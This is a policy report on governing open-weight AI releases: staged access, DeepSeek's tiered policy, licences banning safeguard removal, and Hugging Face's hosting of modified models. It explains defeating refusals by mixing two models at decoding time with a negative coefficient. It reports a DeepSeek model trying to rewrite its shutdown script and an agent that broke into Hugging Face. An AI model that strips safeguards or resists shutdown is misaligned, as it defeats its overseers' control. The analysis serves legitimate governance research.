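Early access was patterned on Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which let a small group of trusted organisations use Claude Mythos Preview before the public could. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. Security researchers have long treated individual flaws similarly, telling the software's maker privately and giving it time to prepare a fix.

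Hosted fine-tuning, the least familiar step, lets customers train the model on their own data while the parameters stay with the provider, which can monitor the training and revoke access. Thinking Machines says this preserves most of the benefits of openness but admits that it allows more misuse than an ordinary API. The company sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. Hosted fine-tuning is also little help to a hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own machines.

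Thinking Machines relied on testing Inkling before release rather than putting it through all these stages. Besides its own tests and the fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests, it gave early access to four outside organisations, which looked at general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, dangerous technical abilities, and behaviour such as scheming or sabotage. The company also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make existing dangers more accessible. In its view, showing that a model doesn't extend the most dangerous abilities is important but insufficient.

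Thinking Machines has not yet said how much evidence a model should need to move to the next stage, what should stop it, or how to measure whether society is ready. These are the hardest parts of the proposal, and without them a developer could treat the stages as a timetable and release the model regardless of the test results. But the stages also have to move quickly enough for defenders' work to remain relevant as newer models appear.

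### Three zones of risk

Z.ai and Concordia AI offer a more general way of choosing between publishing, waiting and holding back. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sorts releases into three zones:

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards or retrains the model for harm | Publish the parameters |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with additional measures | Restrict access or release in stages |
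| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a limit set for a particular danger | Suspend or postpone the release |

The choice of zone depends on the settings in which people will use the model, the people or faults that could cause harm, the model's dangerous abilities, and society's resilience. The first three raise the risk, and the fourth determines how much of it people can absorb. For example, if companies that make DNA to order began checking every request for dangerous sequences, a model rated red for its knowledge of biology might move to yellow without any change by its developers.

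Z.ai and Concordia AI conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because it lacks the host's protections. They don't say how much lower, and they recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate limit for each factor. They also recommend repeating the relevant tests whenever the method of release changes, so approval to offer a model through an API would not cover releasing its weights for download.

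If a developer discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, it can't suspend the release. It can only warn people, work with hosting platforms and help strengthen defences. The zones are therefore most useful before the developer decides whether to release the model, when the evidence about how people will modify it is weakest.

### DeepSeek's separate approvals

DeepSeek's policy sets rules for the company based on similar reasoning. DeepSeek published a 12-page summary on its website on 3 December 2026, but the document had disappeared by the following day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article by the Chinese news outlet 观察者网 based on copies users had saved. The outlet gave no reason for the removal, so it is uncertain whether DeepSeek will apply the policy in this form.

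DeepSeek says in the document that it remains committed to open-weight releases, which it usually makes under the permissive MIT licence. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that the main change is that hosting and downloading need separate approvals. DeepSeek could therefore offer a model through its website and API while keeping the weights private.

Both decisions cover four areas of risk:

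- Cyberattacks, especially large-scale ones.
- Chemical and biological risks, including whether the model makes it easier to design, obtain or use a weapon.
- Harmful manipulation, meaning the persuasion or deception of large numbers of people or of influential decision-makers.
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

赵 (2026) reports in the Beijing News article *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that the last area includes a model copying or improving itself, deceiving people, seeking power or resisting changes to its goals. Each evaluation assesses what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The results for capabilities and tendencies may be the same for a hosted and a downloaded model, but the results for safeguards can differ greatly because DeepSeek's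 filters protect only the hosted one.

### The three tiers

DeepSeek compares each candidate with two groups of existing models: the strongest that anyone can download, and the leading closed models available through an API. It does this separately for each area of risk, because a model with an unremarkable overall ranking could still be the most dangerous in one field. The fullest account of the resulting tiers comes from 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, written for a Chinese technology site:

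| Tier | Ability in the area of risk | Conditions for publishing the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, safeguards that preferably keep working after release, testing without service-level safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
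| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is an outcome the company considers unacceptable. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework for open-weight models is a companion to that general framework. The analysis considers where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it and which of its abilities would make that harm possible. For an L3 model, the analysis has to show that the remaining risk stays far enough below the red line.

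If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not release the model. It can pause, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Removing the ability is the most attractive option but probably the hardest to carry out. In tests of TAR, knowledge that a finished model seemed to have lost could return after a little fine-tuning, so a developer may have to filter the data and train a new model.

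### One model through the tiers

Suppose DeepSeek can score a new model's dangerous ability in each area from 0 to 100. The scores below are invented, and the real policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers.

| Area of risk | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 55 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 66 | 50 | 65 | L3 |
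| Harmful manipulation | 48 | 52 | 60 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 45 | 58 | L1 |

The new model averages 54, well below the closed model's 63. An overall ranking would have put it in L2 and obscured its biology result, which is slightly better than the closed model's.

DeepSeek might still approve the model for its own website if tests showed that the filters reliably caught dangerous questions about biology. To publish the parameters, it would have to meet the L3 condition in biology and the L2 conditions in cybersecurity. The two L1 results add no special conditions and don't cancel the others.

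Suppose the red-line analysis shows too small a safety margin in biology. DeepSeek withholds the parameters and trains another version without the most hazardous documents. This version scores 57 in biology, which is L2, and its scores in the other areas are unchanged. DeepSeek tests it without service-level safeguards, considers releasing it in stages as Z.ai did, and asks the committee for approval. If the committee approves, DeepSeek makes the filtered version downloadable and keeps the original on its own servers.

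A year later, the strongest open-weight model scores 68 in biology and the leading closed model scores 78. The original version still scores 66, which now puts it in L1. DeepSeek could therefore publish it under the standard procedure in that area, although its biology capability has not changed since the company held it back.

### What the tests leave in place

For every model it plans to publish, DeepSeek says it will run tests without the filters that surround its hosted service. DeepSeek had commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate its V4-Pro model, and Concordia published the findings in late November. In one test, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews. Testing only the hosted version would have underestimated how often a downloaded copy might behave this way.

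Concordia AI and Z.ai left loss of control out of the framework they wrote together because they saw no substantial evidence that publishing a model's parameters makes this danger worse. The threefold difference is some evidence that it can, though it comes from one test of one developer's model. DeepSeek's decision to include loss of control looks like the safer choice.

Testing a model without its filters is less demanding than the worst-case testing that OpenAI and Thinking Machines carried out. Press accounts of DeepSeek's policy describe removing the filters but don't mention removing the model's trained refusals. A very knowledgeable model could therefore be placed in tier L1 because it refused to answer, just as the released gpt-oss, with its refusals intact, scored zero on a test of biological threats.

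Z.ai and Concordia AI are clearer on this point. They say that developers of open-weight models should simulate fine-tuning and other tampering, and judge a model by the most a well-resourced actor could get it to do. If DeepSeek's experts read "without safeguards" in this broader sense, their test would be much more informative.

The comparison with closed models has the opposite problem. DeepSeek can't switch off another company's filters, so a closed model may refuse questions it could answer. Its score would then be too low, and DeepSeek's model would reach L3 too easily. This errs on the side of caution, but it makes the boundary between L2 and L3 less reliable.

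The tiers also rate each model individually, so a small model could qualify for L1 and still steer a larger one towards dangerous answers when the two are combined at decoding time. The policy considers safeguards that keep working after release, but these help here only if they affect the knowledge stored in the model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The width of L2 depends on the gap between the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed ones. As mentioned earlier, the *International AI Safety Report* estimated this gap at less than a year overall in February 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months in cybersecurity in August. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports a much longer estimate from leading Chinese AI founders, who put China about two years behind the United States because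 of its shortage of computing power. That figure compares two countries rather than open and closed models, so it is a poor guide to DeepSeek's tiers.

Suppose the leading closed model gains two points a month on a test of dangerous cybersecurity ability, and open-weight models follow the same path four to seven months later. L2 would span 8 to 14 points. If the gap shrank to one month, L2 would span only two points, and almost any model that beat the best open one would go straight to L3, so DeepSeek's strictest conditions would apply to more of its releases. If the gap grew, more releases would fall into L2.

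The gap also indicates how long the strictest conditions would apply to a particular ability. If it stays at four to seven months, open-weight models will have an ability that only the leading closed models have today after about that time. A model slightly weaker than those open-weight models would then count as L1 and no longer need a red-line analysis. DeepSeek could cause this change itself, because publishing the strongest open-weight model would raise the level against which its next release is compared.

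A moving bar, like any test of marginal risk, lets small increases in risk accumulate. DeepSeek seems aware of the problem. 程 reports that the company's risk estimates will record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, along with the likelihood and severity of harm and the uncertainty about both. DeepSeek also reserves the right to stop any release whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Neither rule sets a fixed limit on accumulated risk.

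Other developers' choices also affect the policy. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced measures to make their advanced models less able to carry out cyberattacks. If these measures work, the strongest open-weight model will improve more slowly in cybersecurity, and DeepSeek's next models will be more likely to need committee approval. If a less cautious company publishes a very capable model instead, DeepSeek's conditions will loosen even if DeepSeek doesn't change its policy.

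### Who makes the decision

The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the company's safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can choose to invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews adds that safety evaluators must be organisationally independent of those who manage releases. This gives the evaluators some protection from pressure to approve a launch, but the committee that receives their findings includes people responsible for the product. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep their own safety commitments when these conflict with commercial interests.

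DeepSeek sets no numerical limits for the safety margin. A published limit would let outsiders notice if the company changed its standard between one model and the next. With expert judgement, the committee could treat two models differently and defend both decisions. Numerical limits also have weaknesses, since a developer can choose an easy test or a generous threshold, or keep the threshold secret, as OpenAI did with its biology thresholds for gpt-oss.

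Each model card is supposed to confirm that DeepSeek evaluated the model, name the areas of risk, summarise the results and give reasons for publishing it. ChinaTechNews notes that the company does not promise to publish the full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models. Outsiders could learn that the committee found the margin sufficient without learning how large or uncertain it was. They could run their own tests on the published parameters, but by then DeepSeek could not undo the release.

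The Chinese government may eventually provide an outside check. Cheung and Wang describe an emerging system in which developers could freely release models with basic abilities, those with frontier abilities would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay within China. *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, in Tech Policy Press, notes that the government already has the power to stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's parameters. It had not used that power against DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, which suggests that officials did not consider their open release an unacceptable risk.

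## Licence terms that forbid removing safeguards

A developer that publishes a model's parameters can no longer control how people run it, but it can set rules in a licence. Some licences allow almost any use, while others ban particular uses. Meta and NVIDIA have also forbidden users to bypass a model's safeguards, although both companies released models without that rule in 2026. None of the licences described here mentions decoding-time combination, so whether they restrict it depends on how one reads their more general terms.

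### Licences that allow almost any use

DeepSeek releases most of its recent models under the MIT licence, a short, decades-old software licence. According to ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Model License*, anyone may use, change, share and sell the model, as long as they keep the copyright and permission notices in copies they distribute. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the similar Apache 2.0 licence, which also requires people who distribute altered files to mark the changes, and ends a user's patent licence if they sue, claiming that the released work infringes a patent.

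Neither licence restricts what people use a model for or mentions safeguards. Someone who removes every refusal from an MIT-licensed DeepSeek model keeps all the rights the licence grants. Using the model to commit fraud is still a crime, but it doesn't breach the licence.

### Restrictions that users must pass on

DeepSeek licensed some earlier models on stricter terms. A participant in *DeepSeek-R1*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, noted that the company had released R1 under the MIT licence but V2 and V3 under its own licence. Legaltech News' *Open Source Licensing* (2025), written by lawyers, mistakenly attributed the custom licence to R1.

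That licence bans a list of uses, including any military use. DeepSeek defines "use" to include running, fine-tuning and evaluating the model, and requires anyone who offers the model to others to hold them to the same restrictions. According to DeepSeek's FAQ, people who publish a modified version may choose a different licence, but it must include at least the original restrictions. So if a company adapts the model for legal drafting and publishes the result, the restrictions also apply to law firms that use it. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which became well known in 2022 through the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion, work the same way.

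These restrictions cover what the model is used for. A novelist who weakens the model's refusals to write a crime scene probably complies with them, while an army that uses the model violates them even if it leaves every refusal in place.

### Meta's Llama terms

The licence for Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (2024) allows users to modify the model and own their modifications if they follow an acceptable use policy. The policy bans many harmful or illegal uses, such as fraud and writing malware. It also forbids users to "intentionally circumvent or remove" limits on use and "other safety measures", or to switch on functions that Meta has disabled. Users also may not interact with third-party models designed to generate unlawful content or engage in harmful conduct.

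Meta may end the licence if a user breaks any of its terms, and the user must then delete the model. The licence doesn't end automatically, so Meta has to find out about the breach and decide to act.

Meta added the rule against circumventing safeguards during 2024. It is missing from the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* but appears in the policy for Llama 3.3 that December and in the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, and *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* puts everything in that release under Apache 2.0 instead. The older terms still apply to the Llama models.

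### NVIDIA's changing terms

NVIDIA's Open Model License of April 2025 was stricter than Meta's policy. It automatically ended the rights of anyone who bypassed a safety guardrail or reduced its effectiveness. In October, NVIDIA (2025) added an exception for users who replaced the guardrail with a "substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". A hospital could then replace a model's refusal to discuss overdoses with its own filter that allows doctors' questions.

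The separate Open Model Agreement that NVIDIA (2026) published in April 2026 has no guardrail clause. The licence it grants is irrevocable, except that a user who sues over alleged copyright or patent infringement by the model can lose it. The NVIDIA Community Model License, which covers other models, still forbids users to bypass guardrails.

| Terms | Date | Rule on bypassing safeguards | Result of breaking that rule |
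|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | None | Not applicable |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | No intentional circumvention or removal | Meta may end the licence |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Same as Llama 3.3 | Meta may end the licence |
| NVIDIA Open Model License | April 2025 | No bypassing or weakening | Rights end automatically |
| NVIDIA Open Model License, revised | October 2025 | No bypassing or weakening without a similar replacement | Rights end automatically |
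| NVIDIA Open Model Agreement | April 2026 | None | Not applicable |
| Muse Glimmer (Apache 2.0) | August 2026 | None | Not applicable |

### Two unmodified models

Someone could download a model tuned for helpfulness and another tuned for safety, and change neither. They could then combine the models' outputs during decoding, with a mixing coefficient of 1.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second. In the earlier example, these coefficients lowered the chance of refusal from 30% to 6%.

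Combining two models at decoding time is probably not a modification, because both sets of parameters stay unchanged. Meta and NVIDIA define their models to include some of the accompanying software, so rewriting the developer's decoding code might count as one. But all these licences allow modifications, and users' main duties, such as including notices, apply only when they distribute something.

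It is less clear whether the mixture is a derivative model. In the October 2025 licence, NVIDIA counts any "works based on the Model" as derivative models but excludes outputs. The mixture exists only as a calculation on the models' predictions, which suggests it is closer to an output. The 2026 agreement is clearer, because NVIDIA excludes works that "remain separable" from the original, and a user can separate the two models in a mixture just by not running one of them.

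The answer would change if the user trained a new model to reproduce the mixture's predictions, as *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* describes. Under the OpenAtom Model License, a Chinese licence reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, derivatives include models created by transferring patterns from another model's outputs. Under the Llama licences, anyone who used Llama to train such a model and distributed it would have to start the model's name with "Llama".

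Whether a use breaks a rule about purpose depends more on what the user asks the mixture to do than on the coefficients. Using the mixture to write malware would break Meta's policy even if the safety-tuned model had a positive coefficient, while a violent short story might break no rule about purpose even if that coefficient were negative.

Meta's rule on third-party models could apply to the combination if someone had trained the second model to give illegal help. It might also cover a defence such as SAFEINFER, which runs a harmful model to subtract its predictions, because the rule has no exception for using such a model to make Llama safer.

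### Is a negative coefficient a way round a safeguard?

Meta's wording probably covers a user who chooses a negative coefficient to defeat refusals. The user might reply that the safety-tuned model still works exactly as Meta released it, and that "safety measures" means only filters and access controls. But Meta's page for *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025) lists fine-tuning under "Safeguards", and *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that many developers describe reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way to make models less likely to violate their use policies. It would be odd for a rule protecting safety measures to exclude training that helps enforce the policy.

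The user has a better defence if the reduced safety was a side effect, because Meta forbids only intentional circumvention. Meta also tells developers in its model card that they are "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case". Someone who adjusts the coefficients to stop a museum-guide chatbot refusing questions about medieval warfare could argue that Meta invited this.

NVIDIA's 2025 wording fits decoding-time combination more closely because it includes reducing a guardrail's effectiveness. It also covers any "associated safety guardrail hyperparameter", meaning a setting chosen by a person rather than learned by the model. If NVIDIA supplied a decoder with a safety-tuned model and a recommended coefficient, lowering that coefficient would fit this description almost exactly. Our user chose their own coefficient, so NVIDIA would have to argue that the trained refusals are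 the guardrail and that subtraction weakens them. The October version would still allow the subtraction if the user added a similar safeguard.

| Licence | Is the mixture a derivative model? | Is lowering safety a breach in itself? |
|---|---|---|
| MIT or Apache 2.0 | Probably not | No |
| DeepSeek's earlier licence | Probably not | Probably not, though restrictions on purpose still apply |
| Llama 3.3 or 4 | Probably not | Probably, if the user intends to defeat safeguards |
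| NVIDIA, October 2025 | Unclear | Probably, unless the user adds a similar safeguard |
| NVIDIA, April 2026 | No | No |

The answer is different when the coefficient is zero, because the user is then running the helpful model as its developer released it, and these licences don't require anyone to run a second model for protection. Similarly, someone who runs a pretrained Llama checkpoint by itself isn't bypassing refusal training, because that checkpoint has had none. But mixing it with the aligned version to weaken the aligned version's refusals, as DeRa allows, could break Meta's rule, even if the mixture refused more often than the pretrained model.

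When the models come from different developers, the user has to comply with both licences. NVIDIA's clause protects only guardrails contained in its own model. Meta's phrase "other safety measures" has no such limit, so it might apply when someone uses a Llama model to weaken gpt-oss's refusals, even though OpenAI's licence would allow it.

### Harmless combinations and accidental breaches

Some terms restrict combinations that have nothing to do with safety. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) shows that Meta removed a clause that had barred people from using Llama 3 or its output to improve any other large language model. Under that clause, using two small Llama 3 models to make another company's model better at mathematics, as in proxy tuning, could have breached the licence. The NVIDIA Community Model License still has a similar restriction, though NVIDIA can give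 written permission.

NVIDIA's guardrail clause doesn't mention intent, and ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident. A company that fine-tuned an NVIDIA model under the April 2025 terms could therefore have lost its rights without realising it had weakened anything. The October exception helps only if the company already has a suitable replacement safeguard.

Meta's Llama 4 licence grants individuals living in the European Union no rights to the family's multimodal models, which process images as well as text. Someone living in Paris therefore has no licence to download one and run it directly, whatever coefficients they use to combine it with other models, but they may use another company's product that contains it.

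### What courts have and have not settled

All of this is an interpretation of the wording. No court appears to have decided whether changing a decoder's coefficients bypasses a safeguard or creates a derivative model. Courts also have not settled whether a developer owns copyright in a model's parameters.

In the United States, copyright protects original works by human authors. A federal appeals court confirmed that a work needs a human author in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture that its owner said an AI system had made by itself. A training program calculated the numbers in Llama, and nobody at Meta chose them individually. Meta could argue that its staff made creative choices in selecting the data and designing the training, but it is uncertain whether those choices are enough for copyright. NVIDIA's 2026 agreement describes the model, including its parameters, as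 a "work of authorship", but a company can't create copyright through a definition in a licence.

If copyright protects parameters, the developer has a fairly strong position. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence could be copyright infringement as well as a breach of contract. NVIDIA's 2025 licence makes its grant "explicitly conditioned" on full compliance, the kind of wording that matters under that decision.

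Even without copyright, a developer may have a contract with the user. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), another US appeals court enforced a licence against a man who had bought a database of telephone listings, while assuming that copyright did not protect the listings. Meta seems to have prepared for a lack of copyright protection. Its licence covers its intellectual property "or other rights", and its download page on Hugging Face requires people to accept the terms and give their contact details.

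A contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. A person who copies Llama from a friend's disk may never have seen the licence terms, and using the model might not count as accepting them. To win compensation, Meta would also have to show what it had lost. That loss is much harder to value when someone removes safeguards by combining models with a mixing coefficient of −0.5 than when a customer fails to pay.

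### Enforcement

Most breaches of these terms would go unseen because they would happen on users' own computers. Fine-tuning produces new parameters, which others can examine if someone publishes them, but combining models at decoding time produces only text, and the user can reset the coefficients afterwards.

Someone could also publish a short file that names two models and gives a pair of coefficients, without distributing either model. Meta's policy forbids users to "facilitate" circumvention, so it might cover the file's author if they had accepted the Llama licence, but it would be hard to use against an author who hadn't.

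A licence is also unlikely to deter people who want to commit serious crimes. Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* argued in 2024 that Meta's acceptable use policy "has no teeth", because the company can't stop anyone from misusing parameters it has already published. It accused Meta of using such policies to avoid responsibility for its decision to release the parameters.

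This criticism is convincing about anonymous individuals but less so about businesses, which have customers, money and reputations to lose. Suppose a company sold access to a Llama mixture that it advertised as never refusing. Meta could see the advertisement, end the licence and threaten to sue, and the company's lawyers might well stop the product before launch. The terms also give large firms a reason to check what their engineers do with a model.

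Companies that host models also pass the licence terms on to many more people. Databricks' *Applicable model developer licenses and terms* lists the licences and use policies for models on its service and makes customers responsible for following them. Because Meta forbids users to "allow others" to misuse Llama, a host that knowingly offered a setting to defeat refusals would risk losing its own licence.

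Licence restrictions can also support takedown requests. If someone uploads a Llama model with its refusals removed, Meta can point to the rule they broke. DeepSeek has no comparable complaint about a modified version of a model it released under the MIT licence, unless the uploader also removed the required notices. A formal copyright complaint would still raise the question of whether copyright covers model parameters, but a hosting platform can choose to remove the model without settling that question.

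### The open-source objection

Many open-source developers object to any licence that restricts what people may do with a model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open-source software, does not approve licences that exclude particular people or fields of activity. According to OSAI Index (2025), which rates the openness of AI models, the initiative does not recognise the Llama 4 licence.

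Part of the objection is that custom restrictions make models harder to use and combine. Developers can combine software under standard permissive licences without asking what each author considers harmful. Under custom restrictions, they have to interpret phrases such as "harmful conduct", and three models may come with three different policies. A small charity without a lawyer may avoid the models altogether, even if its plans are harmless.

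Another objection, on principle, is that use restrictions let a private company decide which lawful activities are acceptable. A ban on military use, for example, covers a field hospital as well as a missile factory. Supporters of open source generally prefer to leave those decisions to legislators and courts, which apply the same rules whichever model someone uses.

The need for safety research is a particularly strong argument against a ban on circumvention. Outside researchers who want to know what a Llama model could do if misused have to remove its safeguards intentionally, as Dombrowski and colleagues did in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. Meta's rule has no exception for research. A careful university might therefore stop a useful test, while people who plan to misuse the model would remove the safeguards anyway. Meta could solve much of this problem by allowing researchers to remove safeguards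 for testing, as long as they don't publish the altered model.

The objection is weaker against NVIDIA's October 2025 guardrail clause, which lets users replace a safeguard with another that suits their work. A developer who considers most use restrictions excessive might reasonably accept this clause for a very capable model. It would still be vague, and users would have to guess which replacements NVIDIA considered similar enough.

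Permissive terms also help a company attract developers. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) describes Muse Glimmer as an attempt to win them back from Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Amanda Brock, who leads the industry group OpenUK, welcomed the change to a true open-source licence but pointed out that Meta had not released the training data or code. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the new licence a step up from the "janky" Llama licences.

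On Muse Glimmer's model card, Meta still refers developers to a usage policy. The model's Apache 2.0 licence doesn't require users to follow such a policy, so a user who ignored the policy would probably keep the right to run, modify and share the model.

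## Hugging Face: what happens to restrictions after release

Developers usually publish open-weight models on Hugging Face, the dominant hosting platform. It had more than 18 million users and 3 million models when NVIDIA agreed to buy it (Huang, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, 2026). Many of those models are modified versions of others, and they often omit the original licence restrictions, which are unlikely to influence people who never see them. Hugging Face can remove a modified model, but it has nothing to remove when someone combines two unmodified models on their own computer.

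### Tracing a model's ancestors

In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined 2,142,823 public repositories they collected from Hugging Face in October 2025. A repository holds a model's files and usually a description. The researchers wanted to know how often a ban on uses such as surveillance or malware was still visible in versions that other people had made from a restricted model.

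They traced descent by searching each repository's tags, description and name for a parent model and matching the results against the full list of repositories. This produced 1,033,781 links between parents and children. The children included fine-tuned models, compressed copies and merged models, which combine the parameters of several parents. The researchers checked 417 repositories against GPT-5's reading of the same pages. About 94% of the links they found were correct, and they found about 94% of the links that existed, but they wrongly assigned a parent to about three in ten of the repositories that had none. The method also can't trace a model whose uploader leaves no clue to its origin.

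A rule-based program then searched the licence texts for prohibited uses. In a test on 200 licences, 96% of those it marked as restrictive really were, and it found 91% of the restrictive ones. The main analysis followed 1,916 restricted models and their 133,812 descendants over ten generations.

### How quickly the restrictions disappeared

The share of descendants with a visible restriction halved every 1.31 generations. On the fitted curve, 59% still have a visible restriction after one generation, 35% after two, 20% after three and about 2% after seven. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen families all showed large losses.

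Xu and colleagues also measured how often public information was enough to tell whether a restriction applied. It was not enough if the model or one of its ancestors had no recognisable licence, or if a merged model's parents had conflicting terms that its page did not resolve. It was enough for 38% of first-generation descendants. The share was sometimes above 50% in the next three generations, then fell to 26% after six generations and 9% after seven.

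The researchers chose 20% as the point at which the system fails, which puts their "governance horizon" at seven generations. With a 40% threshold, it would have been one generation, so seven is a generous estimate of how far anyone can rely on the labels.

A missing label does not cancel the original terms, and they can sometimes still be found. The researchers used public information to find a restricted ancestor for every descendant in the main analysis. A company's lawyers could do the same for one important model, but a small developer choosing among dozens probably wouldn't.

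Merging is the practice in the study most like decoding-time combination. Uploaders gave merged models a permissive licence 6.6% of the time when the parents included both restricted and unrestricted models, compared with 4.5% when all the parents were restricted. The difference is small, and the age of the models may explain some of it.

Restrictions are even less likely to survive when developers build a model into an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that licences written specifically for machine learning, which may ban uses such as surveillance, survived this step only 4.2% of the time.

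Restrictions persisted better in ordinary software. Xu and colleagues studied Python packages that depend on others released under the GPL, a licence that requires modified versions to keep the same terms. They scored each package's licence from 0 for permissive to 1 for the GPL. The average fell to 0.53 after one dependency step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. The comparison is rough because the researchers measured how strict the software licences were, but only whether models had restrictions.

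Their explanation is still plausible. A Python package has a machine-readable list of the other packages it needs, and each of those keeps its own licence. A fine-tuned model incorporates its parent, so the parent's terms remain visible only if the uploader repeats them. A decoding-time combination shared as a list of models to download is more like a Python package, because each model still comes with its own licence.

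### Repairing the labels

Xu and colleagues simulated ways for Hugging Face to fill in missing licence information. Under an inheritance rule, an unlabelled model takes the strictest terms among its ancestors, but stays unlabelled if none of them has recognisable terms. Under a mandatory declaration rule, the platform marks such a model as restricted. The table gives the average horizon in generations:

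| Share of unlabelled models covered | Inheritance only | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 |

The results at 75% ranged from seven or eight generations to more than 30 across simulations. Mandatory declaration also does better partly because it supplies an answer where the evidence contains none. Marking a model as restricted by default could discourage people from using it even if its creator wanted no restrictions.

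Platforms could also check the models themselves for evidence of descent. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) presents a test meant to expose illicit derivatives, but running it requires access to both the original model and the suspected derivative. Xu and colleagues suggest embedding licence information in a model's parameters or keeping a central register of descent. They acknowledge that these techniques are at an early stage. Someone who deliberately removes safeguards may also try to remove an embedded record.

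### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face's own rules apply whatever a model's licence allows. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* reproduces its ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". The policy also bans content that attempts to generate malicious code.

The cyberattack rule depends on what a model was designed to do, but the rule on child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material also covers what people could do with it. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders must take steps beforehand to minimise the risk that anyone could use their content to generate such material.

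Hugging Face can remove a model, make it less prominent or close the uploader's account. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), Stokel-Walker reports that in July the platform hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reported over 6,000 in May, up from about 600 in 2024. These are about 0.2% of all models on the platform. The count relies on uploaders' labels, so it misses unlabelled modified models and may include several copies of the same one.

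Stokel-Walker points out that removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily mean designing it for cyberattacks. In early October, Hugging Face took down a modified version of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in stages. The uploader had explicitly marketed the modified version for attacks. Other modified models from the same uploader stayed online, as did some that other accounts had also advertised for offensive use. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one and not the others.

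A rule based on purpose is hard to apply to a model because uploaders can change the description without changing the model's parameters. Marketing is still useful evidence. The software platform GitHub also considers it, along with how a project is configured, according to its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*.

### The case for hosting modified models

Safety researchers such as Dombrowski and colleagues need models without safeguards for their tests. A shared copy saves other teams from having to remove the safeguards themselves and lets them test the same version.

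Security staff may also need a model that will examine malicious code without refusing. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter from July 2026, the computer scientist Andrew Ng describes an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI researchers were testing an autonomous agent and accidentally let it break into the platform and gain access to some datasets and credentials. Ng writes that the guardrails of closed models kept them from helping with the defence, and that an open model helped instead. This is a good argument for giving defenders a model that will do this work, but a weaker one for letting everyone download a model with its safeguards removed.

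Banning every model labelled as having no safeguards from Hugging Face might also make the problem harder to see, because some uploaders would probably drop the label or use another site. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to open-weight models moves the danger to places that are less visible and harder to govern.

The case against hosting these models is that it makes them available to people who couldn't have created them. The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker that the models were "a natural magnet for the bad guys".

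The risk is greatest with the most capable models. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic tests in which GLM-5.3 exploited known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed.

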